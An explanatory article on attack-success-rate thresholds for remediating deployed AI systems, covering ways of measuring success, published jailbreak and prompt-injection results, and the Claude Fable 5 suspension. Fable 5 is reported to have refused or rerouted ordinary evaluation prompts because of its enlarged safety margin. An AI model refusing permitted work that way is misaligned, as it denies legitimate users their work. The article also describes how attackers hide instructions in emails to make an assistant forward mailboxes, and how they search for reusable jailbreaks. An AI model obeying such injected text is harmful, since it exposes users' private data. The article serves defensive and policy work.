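# Attack-success-rate thresholds that trigger remediation in deployed AI systems

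## What an attack success rate is and how a threshold uses it

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts in a defined test that make an AI system do what its safeguards should prevent. If testers make 200 attempts and 6 succeed, the ASR is 3%. Companies use the figure to compare systems, to check whether a fix helped and sometimes to decide when they must act. A threshold is the value of a measure like this at which a stated action becomes due, such as retraining a filter or switching off a feature. Remediation is any action that brings the risk back within the limit, up to withdrawing the whole system.

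Few organisations publish a numerical threshold for a system already in use. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Two of them, xAI's and Magic's, stand out for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. xAI (2025) set a limit of fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries answered, but this was a condition for deploying a model. Its June 2026 framework (xAI, 2026) provides for alerts on "threshold breaches" and for a temporary shutdown, but gives no figure for either. Most of the evidence on ASR thresholds therefore comes from release decisions, scales that rate the severity of a single jailbreak, and cases such as the suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

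The published policies also change often. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document in August 2026. Anyone who quotes a threshold from such a document should also give the document's date.

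### Attacks and safeguards

Most of these systems are built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. A jailbreak is a way of prompting such a model that gets past its safeguards. The attacker is the user, who wants something the developer has decided to withhold, such as help with a weapon. Many jailbreaks work for one request but not the next, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak strictly, as a procedure, automatic or trivially easy for a person, that turns a question into an input that gets the same answer as unrestricted access would.

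In an indirect prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or attached file and waits for someone's AI system to read it. The model receives the user's request and the document together as text, and may follow the hidden instructions as well as the user's.

A hypothetical company sells offices an email assistant that reads 10 million incoming messages and attachments a day across all customers. The assistant summarises them, drafts replies and can send mail on the user's behalf. The company most fears an attack in which a message contains a hidden instruction to forward the contents of the mailbox to a stranger.

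A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harmful use. The developer that Clymer and colleagues imagine uses refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests; classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block requests or outputs they rate as harmful; identity checks; account bans; cash rewards for people who report jailbreaks; and a daily update that patches the vulnerabilities found so far. The invented email assistant has a classifier that scans every document before the main model reads it. The operator also trained the main model never to follow instructions inside documents, and keeps a log of every message the assistant sends.

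An operator can't stop every attack by making a classifier stricter. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) explains that classifiers often miss attacks unlike those in their training data, and that operators have to keep the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, very low. For the invented assistant, even a rate of 0.1% would mean blocking about 10,000 harmless documents a day. Some attacks will therefore succeed, so the operator needs to know how many are too many.

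### What the figure belongs to

The ASR is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Suppose testers write 1,000 documents with hidden instructions and show each to the invented assistant once. If it forwards private mail in 8 cases, the ASR is 0.8%. This figure doesn't describe the language model alone, because it can change substantially with the system around the model, the attack set, the attempt limit or the judge.

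The ASR depends partly on the system being tested. With the classifier switched off, the same 1,000 documents might succeed 95 times, an ASR of 9.5%, even though the model is unchanged. Smaller changes matter too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) includes the standing instructions given to the model and the randomness setting for its output among the conditions of a test.

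The attack set is the collection of attacks used. If a skilled tester studies the invented assistant's classifier and writes 1,000 new documents to get past it (these are adaptive attacks), the rate might be 24%. A badly chosen set can also make a system look worse than it is, because a high ASR on harmless or borderline requests doesn't show that a model is unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" requests from a large published comparison of jailbreaks and found that one was a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests in the category on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were plainly harmless.

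Attack success rate also depends on the number of attempts. ASR at k is the share of attack goals achieved at least once within k attempts. If every document in the first test had an independent 0.8% chance of working on each attempt, the ASR at 10 would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰, or about 7.7%. If instead eight documents always worked and the other 992 never did, the ASR at 10 would still be 0.8%. The single-attempt rate is the same in both cases. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts.

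Chouldechova and colleagues report a starker case. The team that compiled the 160 requests had reported a rate of 31% for one version of Meta's Llama 2 model, with one response per request and no jailbreak. Chouldechova's team sent the same requests to the same model up to 50 times each, at a high randomness setting, and got 83%. The two teams did not use identical judges, so the rates are not exactly comparable, but repeating the plain requests was enough to bring the rate close to the 88% reported for the best jailbreak in the comparison.

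The judge is the person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Suppose the invented assistant sometimes drafts the forwarding message and then waits for the user to press "send". A judge who counts those drafts might find 22 successes in the first test where a stricter one found 8. Even with an agreed definition, judges make mistakes, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how the mistakes enter the result:

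measured ASR = (share of real successes the judge recognises × true rate) + (share of failures the judge miscounts as successes × (1 − true rate))

In one example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are on average 46% and 60%. It follows that the judge recognises 76% of successes on the first system and counts 16% of failures as successes, while on the second it recognises 90% and miscounts 30%. A 50% threshold would therefore put only the second system in breach, although both have the same true rate.

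With a limit of 1%, the invented assistant passes the first test but fails when the classifier is off, when the attacks are adaptive, or when the judge is more generous. Whether it passes with ten tries depends on how its failures are spread. A 1% ASR limit therefore means very little without specified test conditions, including the classifier setting, the attacks, the judge and the number of tries.

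### Capability thresholds, release gates and running thresholds

The word "threshold" has at least three uses in AI safety, and people often run them together.

A capability threshold marks the point at which a model could do serious harm without safeguards. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. Developers check whether a model has reached one by testing what it can do, ideally without refusals interfering, so the result does not measure how well the safeguards hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level a model can, for example, find unknown flaws in secure systems with little or no human guidance. This preliminary assessment was enough for OpenAI to tighten its security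 and pause work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, without anyone needing to break a safeguard.

A release gate is a threshold that a system must meet before deployment. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. Release gates come after capability thresholds. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, describes "enabling capability thresholds" followed by criteria for acceptable training or deployment. A developer can argue that a model below the capability threshold is unable to cause the harm, but once a model crosses it, the developer needs evidence from a red team, people who attack the system on its owner's behalf. ASR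 is part of that evidence. Red teaming can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges, relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

A running threshold applies while people use the system. The Frontier Model Forum has no separate category for it, but repeating the release gate every month would not be enough, because conditions change after release. Clymer and colleagues point out that far more people then search for ways around the safeguards, and that those who find one may share it. The consequences of failure also differ once the product has left the laboratory, because customers depend on it and attackers may already be inside.

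For this reason, their imagined developer releases the system only if the estimated risk is below a threshold T, and keeps testing after release so that it can strengthen safeguards or restrict access before the estimate passes T. T is an amount of expected harm, not an ASR. They estimate expected harm by measuring how long red-teamers need to get harmful requests answered, then estimating how far that delay would deter real attackers. A rule based on ASR could have the same structure.

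### The parts of a usable rule

Such a rule needs eight parts. Here is a complete one for the invented email assistant; the numbers are placeholders.

| Part | Rule for the invented email assistant |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of attempts in which the assistant sends mailbox content to an address the user did not choose; one attempt per document; two trained reviewers judge from the log |
| Attack set | 1,000 documents with hidden instructions, a quarter of them replaced each month with new and adaptive attacks |
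| Limit | More than 1%, that is, 11 or more successes |
| Test schedule | Every week, and before any change to the model or its safeguards goes live |
| Decision-maker | The head of security, or a named deputy, without needing the product team's consent |
| Action | Switch off automatic sending for all customers, so that the assistant only drafts; then repair the safeguard |
| Deadline | Sending off within four hours of the finding; repair within 14 days, or the assistant stops reading mail from outside the customer's organisation |
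| Condition for ending the action | Two weekly tests in a row at 0.5% or less, with the attacks that caused the breach included, and written approval from the head of security |

If a threshold doesn't define the measure, the first bad result will start an argument about whether unsent drafts count as successful attacks. By then it is too late to settle the question neutrally, because some people will want to keep the feature running. If the threshold doesn't specify the attack set, the operator can meet the limit indefinitely by testing against last year's attacks, which the classifier has already learned. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* raised a related complaint that xAI had not specified whether its limit applied with or without jailbreaks.

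If a rule sets no limit, the team has to judge each result as it arrives. Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, defends qualitative thresholds for capabilities because they offer flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. This argument is weaker for a weekly test of a running product, because a team under pressure can explain away attack success rates of 1.2%, then 1.5%, then 2%, each only a little worse than the last. If the rule sets no testing schedule, the only result may be the one from before the launch.

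The rule needs to name both a decision-maker and an action. If it names nobody, the security team will report a breach to the product team, which will ask for more data while the assistant keeps sending mail. A decision-maker with no assigned action has to invent a response during an emergency. *Input threats*, guidance from the software security nonprofit OWASP, recommends that operators define incident criteria before deployment and pair each detection method with a response. It also says that containment of an AI agent should work at the infrastructure level and not depend on the agent's cooperation. For the invented assistant, that means removing its permission to send mail, because an instruction to stop would pass through the same model that the attacker has just misled.

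Clymer and colleagues give their imagined developer a one-month deadline and call the figure arbitrary, though they test it in a simulation. When a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, risk takes three months to pass the threshold, because novices attempting large-scale harm need a long time to make progress. They add that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause such harm within days. The invented assistant has even less time, because one hidden instruction can empty a mailbox in seconds and the assistant reads some 300 million documents a month. Its rule therefore sets a short deadline for the restriction and a longer one for the repair.

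Operators probably forget the ending condition most easily, because people drafting a rule rarely think about what happens after the crisis. OWASP's guidance is to validate an agent's safety before reactivating it. If the rule does not define that validation, a temporary restriction may last for years because no one wants to sign its removal, or a manager may lift it after one good test. One good test is weak evidence, because an assistant whose true attack success rate is still 1% will produce ten or fewer successes in 1,000 attempts more than half the time. The invented rule therefore requires two results at half the limit. It also keeps the attacks that caused the breach in the test set, so the operator cannot pass by replacing them.

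## Choosing what to measure: success per attempt, over many attempts, or cost to the attacker

The rule for the invented email assistant uses the success rate per attempt. The operator could instead use ASR at k, which allows several tries at each goal, or estimate the hours or money an attacker needs to find a jailbreak that works reliably. The right choice depends on what the attacker can do. A thief who emails a hidden instruction to ten thousand strangers gets one try at each mailbox, while a person who wants weapons advice from a chatbot can rephrase the request many times.

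### Success per attempt

Suppose that 100 documents with hidden instructions reach the hypothetical assistant on a typical day, each sent to a different customer, and that the assistant reads each one once. At an ASR of 1%, the company should expect an average of one mail theft a day. This average does not depend on how the failures are spread across documents, so the company can estimate it from just the ASR and the number of malicious documents, as long as the test documents resemble the ones that arrive. The test also needs only one run per document.

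Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, pays members of the public to attack them in competitions. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the results, reports a per-attempt success rate of 2.8% for the November 2026 competition, based on 157,308 successes in 5.7 million messages. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

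The result is very different if we count people instead of messages. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26%) broke a model at least once. In a similar competition in spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, a rate of 3.4%. Despite this low rate per attempt, every AI agent in the competition failed at some point, according to Zou in *Current State of AI Agent Security*.

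Readers can also mistake one measure for the other. When Anthropic tested its browser extension, it gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment but calculated the success rate as a percentage of all attempts. This is a per-attempt rate, and the ASR at 100 from the same test could be much higher.

Even for injected documents, the per-attempt rate can understate the risk, because some attackers can practise. Anyone can buy the invented assistant, so an attacker could open an account, send documents to their own mailbox until one works, and then mail that one to thousands of customers. Each victim's assistant would read the document only once, but the attacker would have found it after hundreds of failures. If the operator's test documents weren't selected this way, the measured ASR will be too low. Against this attacker, the operator needs to know how many tries or hours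 it takes to produce a working document.

### Success within k attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

ASR at k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attacker has an even chance by the 69th attempt and a 95% chance by the 299th. A system with a per-attempt rate of 0.1% reaches the same 63% after 1,000 attempts, so cutting the rate tenfold only means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts. To keep the ASR at 100 attempts down to 1%, the operator would need a per-attempt rate of about 0.01%.

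Real results are usually lower than the formula predicts, because some goals are easy and others very hard, and extra attempts on a goal already achieved add nothing. If attacks on two goals in 100 succeed half the time and attacks on the other 98 never do, the average per-attempt rate is 1%, but the ASR at 100 attempts is only 2%. When goals differ in difficulty, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ has to be calculated for each goal separately and the results averaged. That average is never higher than the formula's result for the average p.

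The formula therefore gives an upper bound only for an attacker who learns nothing between attempts. An attacker who studies each failure may raise p over later attempts and can then exceed the bound.

Attackers also differ in skill. Participants in Gray Swan's November competition sent about 1,260 messages each on average, and 74% of them never succeeded. With an independent 2.8% chance of success per message, almost everyone who sent that many would have succeeded at least once.

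Some developers now publish rates for several values of k in their system cards, which report a model's test results at release. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the indirect prompt injection figures for Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model at up to 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 when the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. The last column below applies the formula to each single-attempt rate.

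| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38.2% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63.0% within 100 | 99.2% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% | VentureBeat |

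For Opus 4.5, the formula is close at ten attempts but far off at 100, by which point every attempt had failed in 37% of cases. For Opus 4.6, it predicts a 99% success rate after 24 attempts, but every attempt had failed in about a fifth of cases even after 200. An operator who estimated the ASR at 100 attempts from a single-attempt test would therefore have overestimated it for both models. The size of the error varies too much for a standard correction to work, so the only safe course is to run the repeated test.

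The same system card for Opus 4.6 also shows that the success rate depends heavily on the setting. With added safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without added safeguards.

Gray Swan's tracker uses k = 15 for indirect prompt injection. iAfrica reports that in the December 2026 results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rates, at 2.3% and 2.5%, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. These figures may not be comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5 in July, because the tracker's changelog refers to version 2.0 of the benchmark.

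The 15 attempts are 15 different attacks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Other tests send the same text repeatedly and rely on the randomness of the model's replies, as Chouldechova and colleagues did with their 50 repetitions. Different attacks probably explore more of a system's weaknesses than repetitions do, so a threshold that only specifies "within 15 attempts" omits an important detail, namely which kind of attempt it counts.

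For chemical and biological misuse, the tracker's headline figure is the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological misuse, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores 5.7% and 6.2%. But people who want help with a weapon can keep trying. At 1.4% per attempt, the formula's upper bound on the chance of at least one success passes 50% after 50 attempts. iAfrica reports that the tracker also showed these safeguards weakening under sustained pressure. The headline figure is useful for comparing 54 models cheaply but would be a poor basis for a limit.

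An operator should base k on how many attempts an attacker can make before being stopped. A k of 20 is defensible if a chatbot provider suspends any account after 20 flagged requests, checks identity documents before opening a new one, and flags most failed attempts. If anyone can open unlimited free accounts, k should be in the thousands, or the provider should measure the attacker's effort instead. The k values of 15, 100 and 200 in the published tests probably reflect testing budgets more than estimates of how many times attackers would try.

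A large k on one goal can also mislead. Willison (2026) describes a public test in which people emailed an AI agent running on Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. After 6,000 attempts nobody had succeeded, and the volume of mail had led Google to suspend the account. If each email had had even an independent 0.1% chance of success, someone would almost certainly have succeeded. This is good evidence about one secret in one agent with explicit rules against obeying emails, but much weaker evidence about other goals or other ways in, since 17.8% of first attempts against the same model succeeded in the graphical test.

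### Hours and money

If an attacker can retry freely and reuse whatever works, the natural measure is the total effort needed to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured this effort in time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies reports that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. The testers still broke every system, so the eventual success rate would have stayed at 100% despite a roughly fortyfold increase in effort.

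Davies attributes the gains to engineering work on safeguards and finds that capability benchmarks account for only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance. An operator who switches to a more capable model therefore can't assume it is harder to break, and has to repeat the test.

A threshold in hours should state the testers' skill, their tools, their access to the system and whether they may build on each other's findings. An attack that takes government specialists seven hours could take a beginner weeks, or the beginner might never succeed. HEAL Security reports Anthropic's claim that outsiders, working for cash rewards, spent over 1,000 hours attacking Claude Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak. If 500 people spent two hours each, that is much weaker evidence than six months of work by one skilled attacker, because the 500 people may all have tried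 the same first steps.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, measures an attacker's effort in dollars in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The paper counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The team wrote 360 such requests, which they call attacker goals, with 72 for each domain. They then assembled 1,500 attacks from 67 mostly public components, 1,000 by combining components at random and 500 with guidance from an experienced red-teamer.

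Running every attack on every goal against four models would have taken more than two million tests. The team therefore began with eight goals per domain and dropped any attack that failed on more than half of them. The survivors faced 24 new goals, with the same pass mark, and those that passed went on to the full 72. Three automated judges had to agree before a reply counted as a success. These were the results for the four main models in July 2026:

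| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |

The average cost is the money spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It applies to an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools but no particular skill. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones, which suggests how much skill adds.

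An attacker doesn't need 63 jailbreaks, however, so Timm and colleagues also estimated how much an attacker should expect to spend to find the first. They multiplied the price of an attempt by the number of attacks the attacker would have to try and the number of attempts per attack, then adjusted for attacks that were near-copies of one another. They assumed that the attacker saves money by trying each attack on eight goals and makes about 100 attempts to confirm it only if it looks promising. In the four domains where random search found anything, the estimates run from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who put every attack through the full test would expect to spend between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini.

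The models rank the same under both assumptions, but whether a model falls below a fixed cost limit can depend on which assumption is used. Timm and colleagues class safeguards as weak below $500 and strong above $5,000. Gemini's cyber safeguards are moderate against the thrifty attacker, at $581, and strong against the wasteful one, at $6,200. If an operator had to act whenever the cost fell below $5,000, Gemini would require action under the thrifty assumption but not under the wasteful one.

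In their calculation, the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak unexpectedly falls as the share of goals it must work on rises, for example from 60% to 90%. This is partly because the attacker needs fewer attempts to confirm that a jailbreak meets a higher threshold. A limit set in dollars therefore also has to specify the required share of goals.

The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models is a statistical lower bound that depends on how much testing the team did. If they had tried more attacks and still found nothing, the bound would have been higher. An operator who wants to show that a system costs at least $50,000 to break would need a larger test, however good the safeguards are.

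Several choices in the test also affect how reliable it is. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack to the target's replies because they cost too much to run at this scale, though such methods can be especially effective against the most robust systems. They also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Compared with human reviewers, the automated judges missed 24% of successful attacks and counted 2% of failed ones as successes, so the reported number of jailbreaks is more likely too low than too high.

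The same publication sets out FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires that no known or easily discovered attack of the tested kinds can reliably get a model to give practical help in the five domains. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fall short of it. Failing is strong evidence of weak safeguards, because other developers already use defences that stop these attacks, but passing proves much less. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. The standard is unusually complete as a technical threshold, with a published measure, a defined kind of attack and in effect a limit of zero. A buyer would still have to specify who decides, what happens after a failure and by when.

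### How rankings change with the measure

In a hypothetical pair of email assistants, A and B, every malicious document has a 1% chance of fooling A each time A reads it, while 3% of malicious documents always fool B and the rest never do.

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR per attempt | 1% | 3% | A |
| ASR at 10 | 9.6% | 3% | B |
| ASR at 100 | 63% | 3% | B |
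| Tries needed to find a document that always works | no such document exists | about 33 on average | A |

A is safer if each document arrives once. If attackers can only resend the same document, B is safer from the fourth attempt onward. But an attacker who can write new documents and test them privately will soon find one that always fools B and can then use it on every customer, while no document works reliably against A. A buyer who saw only the ASR at 100 attempts would choose B, which could be a serious mistake for a product that strangers can test attacks on.

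Published results show similar reversals, though the tests usually differ in more than one way. In the Gray Swan test that Schneier quotes, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. The order was reversed in Anthropic's test of browser agents without added safeguards, where the rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The browser setting may explain the reversal as much as the way of counting does. With two extra layers of protection, the rate for Opus 5 was zero across 129 scenarios.

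Two models can also tie on one measure and differ widely on another. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both resisted all of FAR.AI's jailbreaks, but Gray Swan's prompt injections succeeded within 15 attempts 2.8% of the time against Fable 5 and 20.0% of the time against Sol. Only the second result would help an operator choose between them for the invented email assistant.

Systems with similar attack success rates on single messages can differ much more in longer conversations. Cisco tested 15 models on both. On single messages, attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the rates were 11.16% and 24.68%. Both models would pass a 3% limit on single messages, but only Opus 4.5 would pass a 15% limit on conversations. Three Amazon models had lower rates in conversations than on single messages, so a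 conversation of many turns is a different kind of test from many separate attempts.

FAR.AI's cost estimates rank Grok 4.5's domains differently depending on the calculation, even though the test runs are the same. By average cost, cyber was the weakest domain, at $24 per universal jailbreak. By the expected cost of finding the first one, cyber was the most expensive of the four domains in which the random search succeeded, at $206, while chemical was the cheapest, at $102. One possible reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-copies of each other. Near-copies lower the average cost but don't help an attacker find the first jailbreak.

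The operator of the invented assistant faces both bulk senders and people who practise on their own accounts, so it needs two measures. It could keep the weekly test with its 1% limit and add a quarterly test, whose numbers here are also placeholders. Two outside specialists with ordinary customer accounts would each get 40 hours to produce a document that works on at least half of 50 test mailboxes. The weekly test would catch a general weakening of the safeguards within days. The quarterly test is too slow and expensive for that, but it could reveal a reusable attack that had barely changed the weekly rate. One such document would count as a breach regardless of the weekly rate, because whoever found it could send it to every customer the same day.

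## When a single jailbreak is enough: the Claude Fable 5 suspension and severity ratings

Under the quarterly test for the invented email assistant, one reusable document counts as a breach, whatever the weekly rate. In June 2026 the US government took a similar view of a real product, Claude Fable 5. Within three days of its release, officials had learned of a jailbreak and issued an order that led Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone. Anthropic thought the finding was trivial, but the two sides had no shared way to judge how severe the jailbreak was. Two scales for rating jailbreak severity have appeared since.

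### Why one finding can outweigh a low rate

An ASR is an average over the attacks that testers chose, but real attackers stop using attacks that fail and repeat the ones that work. Suppose a test contains 1,000 attacks, of which 999 never succeed and one succeeds 90% of the time. The ASR is 0.09%, far below a 1% limit. If someone publishes the working attack, every attacker can use it, and the real-world success rate could approach 90% even though the system hasn't changed. The average describes only attackers who haven't found a working attack, so the operator also needs to know how often the best attack succeeds.

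A clean test result doesn't rule out such an attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 attacks in FAR.AI's test, yet AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. Both results can be true because FAR.AI combined mostly public techniques, and a skilled attacker can try others.

Successes also differ in how much harm they do, but an attack success rate weights them equally. A jailbroken model that explains a software flaw covered in any textbook adds as much to the rate as one that finds an unknown flaw in software that hospitals depend on. With a 1% limit, 20 successes of the first kind in 1,000 attempts would be a breach, while a single success of the second kind would not.

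Finally, many findings include a prompt and the model's reply but not the number of failed attempts that came before, so the operator has no success rate to compare with the limit. Someone then has to judge the finding by what it lets an attacker do, how many other tasks it works on and who else could discover it.

### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It released Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, on the same day, but only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a cybersecurity request had to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger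 for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin disrupted ordinary work from the start. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark was 100%.

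Anthropic had reason to think the safeguards were strong. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking them before launch and found no universal jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and the government had not objected.

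On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon gave the government a report on a way around the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. They found flaws in at least four programs, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5 e Fable 5*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials that week, a source told Reuters in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. At least five other companies also called officials between Thursday evening and Friday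 morning, Axios reported.

Amazon has given little explanation. A spokesperson said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative, but cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for feedback. If so, Amazon was checking a new product at officials' request. Otherwise, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had decided on its own that the problem was too serious to leave to Anthropic.

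Officials spent much of Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, gave the government's version (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had come forward with a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model.

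Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a source familiar with Anthropic's position who said the company was suddenly given 90 minutes to remove the model, with no earlier warning of a threat to national security. It also cites officials who said they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company. Both accounts could be true if long talks ended in a short ultimatum, but they leave open whether Anthropic had a realistic chance to repair the safeguard first.

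The directive, an export control, arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, the company suspended both models for all users. Jimmy Goodrich, an expert on export controls at the University of California, told Reuters that the action was "not well thought-out", because it even stopped Canadian and British staff at Anthropic from doing research.

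### What the two sides disagreed about

The government never published detailed reasons. According to Anthropic, the letter did not specify the national security concern, and officials had given only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Another possible reason is that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique, according to a Semafor report described by Fortune, though it was unclear how they had reached that view. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it and that the company blocks its products inside China.

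If the suspicion was right, the case for acting quickly was much stronger, because a technique an adversary has is more urgent than one in a laboratory report. Anthropic was able to look for signs of this, since it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks and the model had been public for only three days. It did not mention searching those records for the technique in its statement on the day or in its later account.

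Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave an attacker nothing new. The company distinguishes between minor jailbreaks, which only reach into the safety margin, narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones. It placed Amazon's finding in the minor group. On 12 June it said the vulnerabilities it had seen were few, simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

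By 30 June, Anthropic had compared the models more fully and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. According to Punto Informatico, Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, went further than Anthropic, denying that Amazon had found a jailbreak at all and calling the technique "defense-oriented prompting".

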